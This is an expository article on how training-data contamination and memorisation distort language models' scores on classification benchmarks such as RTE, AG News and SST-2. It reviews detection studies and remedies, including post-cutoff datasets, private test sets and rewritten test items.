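One RTE premise says that twelve of Jupiter's moons are relatively small and were probably captured. GPT-3.5 continued it with a long paraphrase. After Golchin and Surdeanu trained the model on part of RTE's training split, it produced the real hypothesis, "Jupiter has twelve moons." Their method also detected deliberate training on AG News and a summarisation dataset.

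The tests used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the human judges' verdicts for the classification datasets that are also used in few-shot tests. For RTE, the second split is the validation set.

| Dataset | GPT-4, training split | GPT-4, test or validation split | GPT-3.5, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Exposed | Exposed | No sign |
| IMDb | Exposed | No sign | No sign |
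| RTE | Exposed | No sign | No sign |
| Yelp, five classes | No sign | No sign | No sign |

AG News articles also appear on news sites, so a model that reproduces an article's ending could have seen it there. To test this, Golchin and Surdeanu asked GPT-4 to complete articles with and without naming the dataset. On AG News's test split, the overlap between GPT-4's endings and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 with the name and 0.16 without it. Copies on news sites wouldn't explain that difference, since they don't mention the dataset.

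A clean result on ten items is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the data. If a model can recite 10% of a split, a random sample of ten items will include none of that 10% about 35% of the time. Some models also can't be tested this way. In a later study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety filters stopped it from reproducing dataset items.

The tester supplies the label in step 3, so a matching ending shows only that the model remembers the text. It doesn't show that the model could have supplied the label, which is what the classification score depends on.

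### Prompts that jog the memory

A test prompt shouldn't name a dataset if the name helps a model recite it. The 2026 prompts that Valdes Gonzalez gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 name IMDb, SST-2, AG News or DBpedia in the first line and number the classes as the released files do. His section on limitations doesn't mention contamination. The names probably did little to raise his scores, since neither model got above 92% on AG News, but deleting them would do no harm.

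Deleting the dataset's name from the prompt doesn't stop a model from reproducing memorized items when the prompt has many demonstrations. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 complete 200 training items each from TREC, DBpedia, RTE and WNLI, a small inference dataset. With no demonstrations and no dataset name, it reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items exactly or nearly. With 25 other items from the same dataset in the prompt, it reproduced about 40% on TREC and 53% on DBpedia. The rate on RTE rose more slowly, to 24% with 200 items. Naming the dataset mattered only when there were no demonstrations. Removing the labels from the demonstrations had little effect, except on WNLI, so it was the texts themselves that triggered the recall.

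GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it could recite than on the rest in nearly all settings. Across prompts with 0 to 200 demonstrations, the correlation between its accuracy and the share of items it could recite was 0.91 on TREC and 0.88 on DBpedia, but −0.30 on RTE.

The correlations between recitation and accuracy don't show that memorization raised the scores. Each rests on five prompt sizes, and more demonstrations can improve accuracy and recitation for separate reasons. Items that are easy to complete may also be easy to classify. For example, one TREC question begins "How many cubic feet of space does a", and GPT-4 finished it with "gallon of water occupy?" Those opening words are also enough to classify the answer as a number.

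### Comparing datasets from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a dataset that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Li and Flanigan used this fact to test 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets that included SST-2, RTE and CommitmentBank. For each model, they split the datasets into those released before its data collection and those released after, and counted how often the model beat the majority baseline in each group.

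Models beat the baseline much more often on the older datasets, with and without demonstrations. Li and Flanigan tested 56 pairings of a model with a newer dataset and set aside five in which the model could generate examples of the task on request. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the other 51.

Newer datasets may be harder. Li and Flanigan argue that they aren't, because fine-tuned models do about equally well on old and new ones. But fine-tuning measures how learnable the labels are from many examples. A model with no examples has to guess the labelling conventions from the class names, which is much easier for film reviews than for the central-bank statements and legal wills in some of the newer datasets.

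Most of the 51 pairings also involve weak models. Going by the collection dates, only about seven involve the three strongest, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5. The open models in the study scored close to the majority baseline even on the older datasets, where memory could have helped them. So the result is a good reason to be suspicious of scores from 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't show that models fail on unfamiliar classification tasks.

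A model may have seen a dataset that was released after its training cutoff. GPT-3.5 did notably well on FOMC, a central-bank dataset released after the model's cutoff. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained later versions on the creators' requests.

Their check for whether a model can generate examples of a task is less convincing. Text-davinci-002 and its successors passed it for SST-2, but the examples didn't have to match real SST-2 items. A capable model can write and label a film review without having seen the dataset.

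### Training on the test texts without their labels

Some benchmarks deliberately allow a milder form of exposure. RAFT, for instance, encourages entrants to pretrain on its unlabelled test texts. Opinions differ on whether this is fair. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) quotes both a standard statistics textbook that permits screening steps done without the labels and a 2020 paper that faults an IMDb result because the method had trained on the test reviews.

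Dubey measured the effect on 25 classification tasks with BERT and GPT-2, training three versions of each model:

- one that got no extra texts
- one that first read 50 to 500 unlabelled texts unrelated to the test set
- one that first read the unlabelled test texts, equal in number

All three then trained on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and took the same test. Dubey repeated this 20 to 100 times per task with new samples.

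Reading unrelated texts raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points on average, depending on the model and the sample sizes. Reading the test texts instead of unrelated ones changed accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. The average difference was less than one point on every task. A second pass over the texts, meant to force memorisation, made the models worse by about the same amount whichever texts they had read. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern in a zero-shot version of the experiment, though it may already have seen these datasets in its original training.

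A RAFT entrant who trains on the unlabelled test texts still gets a fair estimate of how the method would do on new texts of the same kind. The ranking can be unfair, though, because methods that use unlabelled texts gain several points over methods that don't, such as ordinary in-context learning. A reader could mistake this gain for better use of the 50 labels. A comparison should therefore give the texts to every method or to none.

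The result also suggests that the first kind of exposure, to source texts alone, does little harm, though the result is weaker evidence about very large models, which may have been trained on many copies of the same text.

### Remedies and what they cost

The surest way to avoid testing a model on data it has seen is to use a dataset newer than the model. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,600 Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English, which native speakers labelled for sentiment and sarcasm. The Reddit comments date from 2024. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) chose BESSTIE over SST-2, MNLI and AG News for the few-shot tests in *Stochastic CHAOS* because it was released after the training data for the open models they tested, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, had been collected. They concede that similar raw text may have been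 in the training data.

A new dataset can end up in later models' training data. BESSTIE's labels are public, so for a model trained in 2026 it may be no less contaminated than SST-2. New datasets have also had less scrutiny. Joshi and colleagues describe BESSTIE's sentiment task as having a neutral class, but Srirag and colleagues discarded texts with no clear polarity and kept two labels. One person labelled each variety of English, and a second person checked only 50 texts from each. The two people's agreement on sentiment, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.61 for Australian English to 0.79 for British.

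A tester can also make a small private test set. Srirag and colleagues paid annotators the equivalent of 22 US dollars an hour. At that rate, having three people each label 500 recent reviews, at 30 seconds per review, would cost about 275 dollars. The tester should keep the labels off the web, as RAFT's organisers tried to do with theirs. Sending the texts to a commercial model can still leak them, along with any labelled demonstrations in the prompt. The FOMC case shows why a tester should first read the provider's terms on training with customer data.

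Rewriting the test items takes less work because the old labels can be reused, but someone has to check that they still fit. Joshi and colleagues perturbed items from SST-2, MNLI and two other datasets, for example by paraphrasing them, and every model they tested lost some performance. Such a drop is hard to interpret, because awkward wording can cause it as easily as the model no longer recognizing the items. A tester can separate the two causes by rewriting a recent dataset in the same way. If accuracy falls by six points on SST-2 and by two on reviews the model can't have seen, about four points of the original SST-2 score may have come from memory.

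Replacing the label names with meaningless ones such as "Foo" and "Bar" requires only a second run. This stops a model from repeating a memorized label word, but a model that has memorized a review as negative can still learn from the demonstrations that "Foo" means negative.

### How much memory could add

One reply to all this is that recalling single items hardly matters if a model also sorts new reviews and news correctly. Simple arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose a model has memorised the labels of a share r of the test items and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is

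s = r + (1 − r)a

so memory adds r(1 − a). A model that gets 95% of unfamiliar SST-2 sentences right would have to memorise a fifth of the labels to gain one point. On SST-5, where a might be 57%, memorising a fifth of the labels would add 8.6 points.

SST-5 is better than SST-2 for checking whether a model has memorised labels, and it uses the same sentences. Without examples, current models do no better on SST-5 than a fully trained RoBERTa, so they evidently haven't memorised many of its labels. This makes large-scale recall of SST-2 labels less likely too, but doesn't rule it out, because those labels also circulate in a separate file.

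There is less evidence from new texts. The papers that Šuppa and Kopčan reran with Jev are recent, but some of their datasets are years older. BESSTIE's published scores come from fine-tuned models, and they differ between varieties of English by more than memorization could plausibly explain. On Google reviews, nine models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.94 for Australian English and 0.64 for Indian English. Comparing old and new reviews can therefore mislead unless the two sets match in language, length and how clear the opinions are. Srirag and colleagues kept only reviews with two or four stars, because a small model scored 0.79 on those and 0.96 on reviews with one or five stars.

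Whether earlier exposure to the data matters also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to sort customer reviews needs to know only that the model handles new ones, even if the skill came from training on SST-2. But success on new reviews doesn't show that the model learned the task from four examples, because it may have been trained on thousands of old ones.

To check whether a model has seen SST-2 before, a tester can run the same prompt on its 872 development sentences and on 500 matched review sentences written after the model's training cutoff. If both scores are near 95%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points. A larger gap in favour of SST-2 would be a reason to suspect that the model memorized it, once the tester has ruled out differences in how the two sets were labelled.
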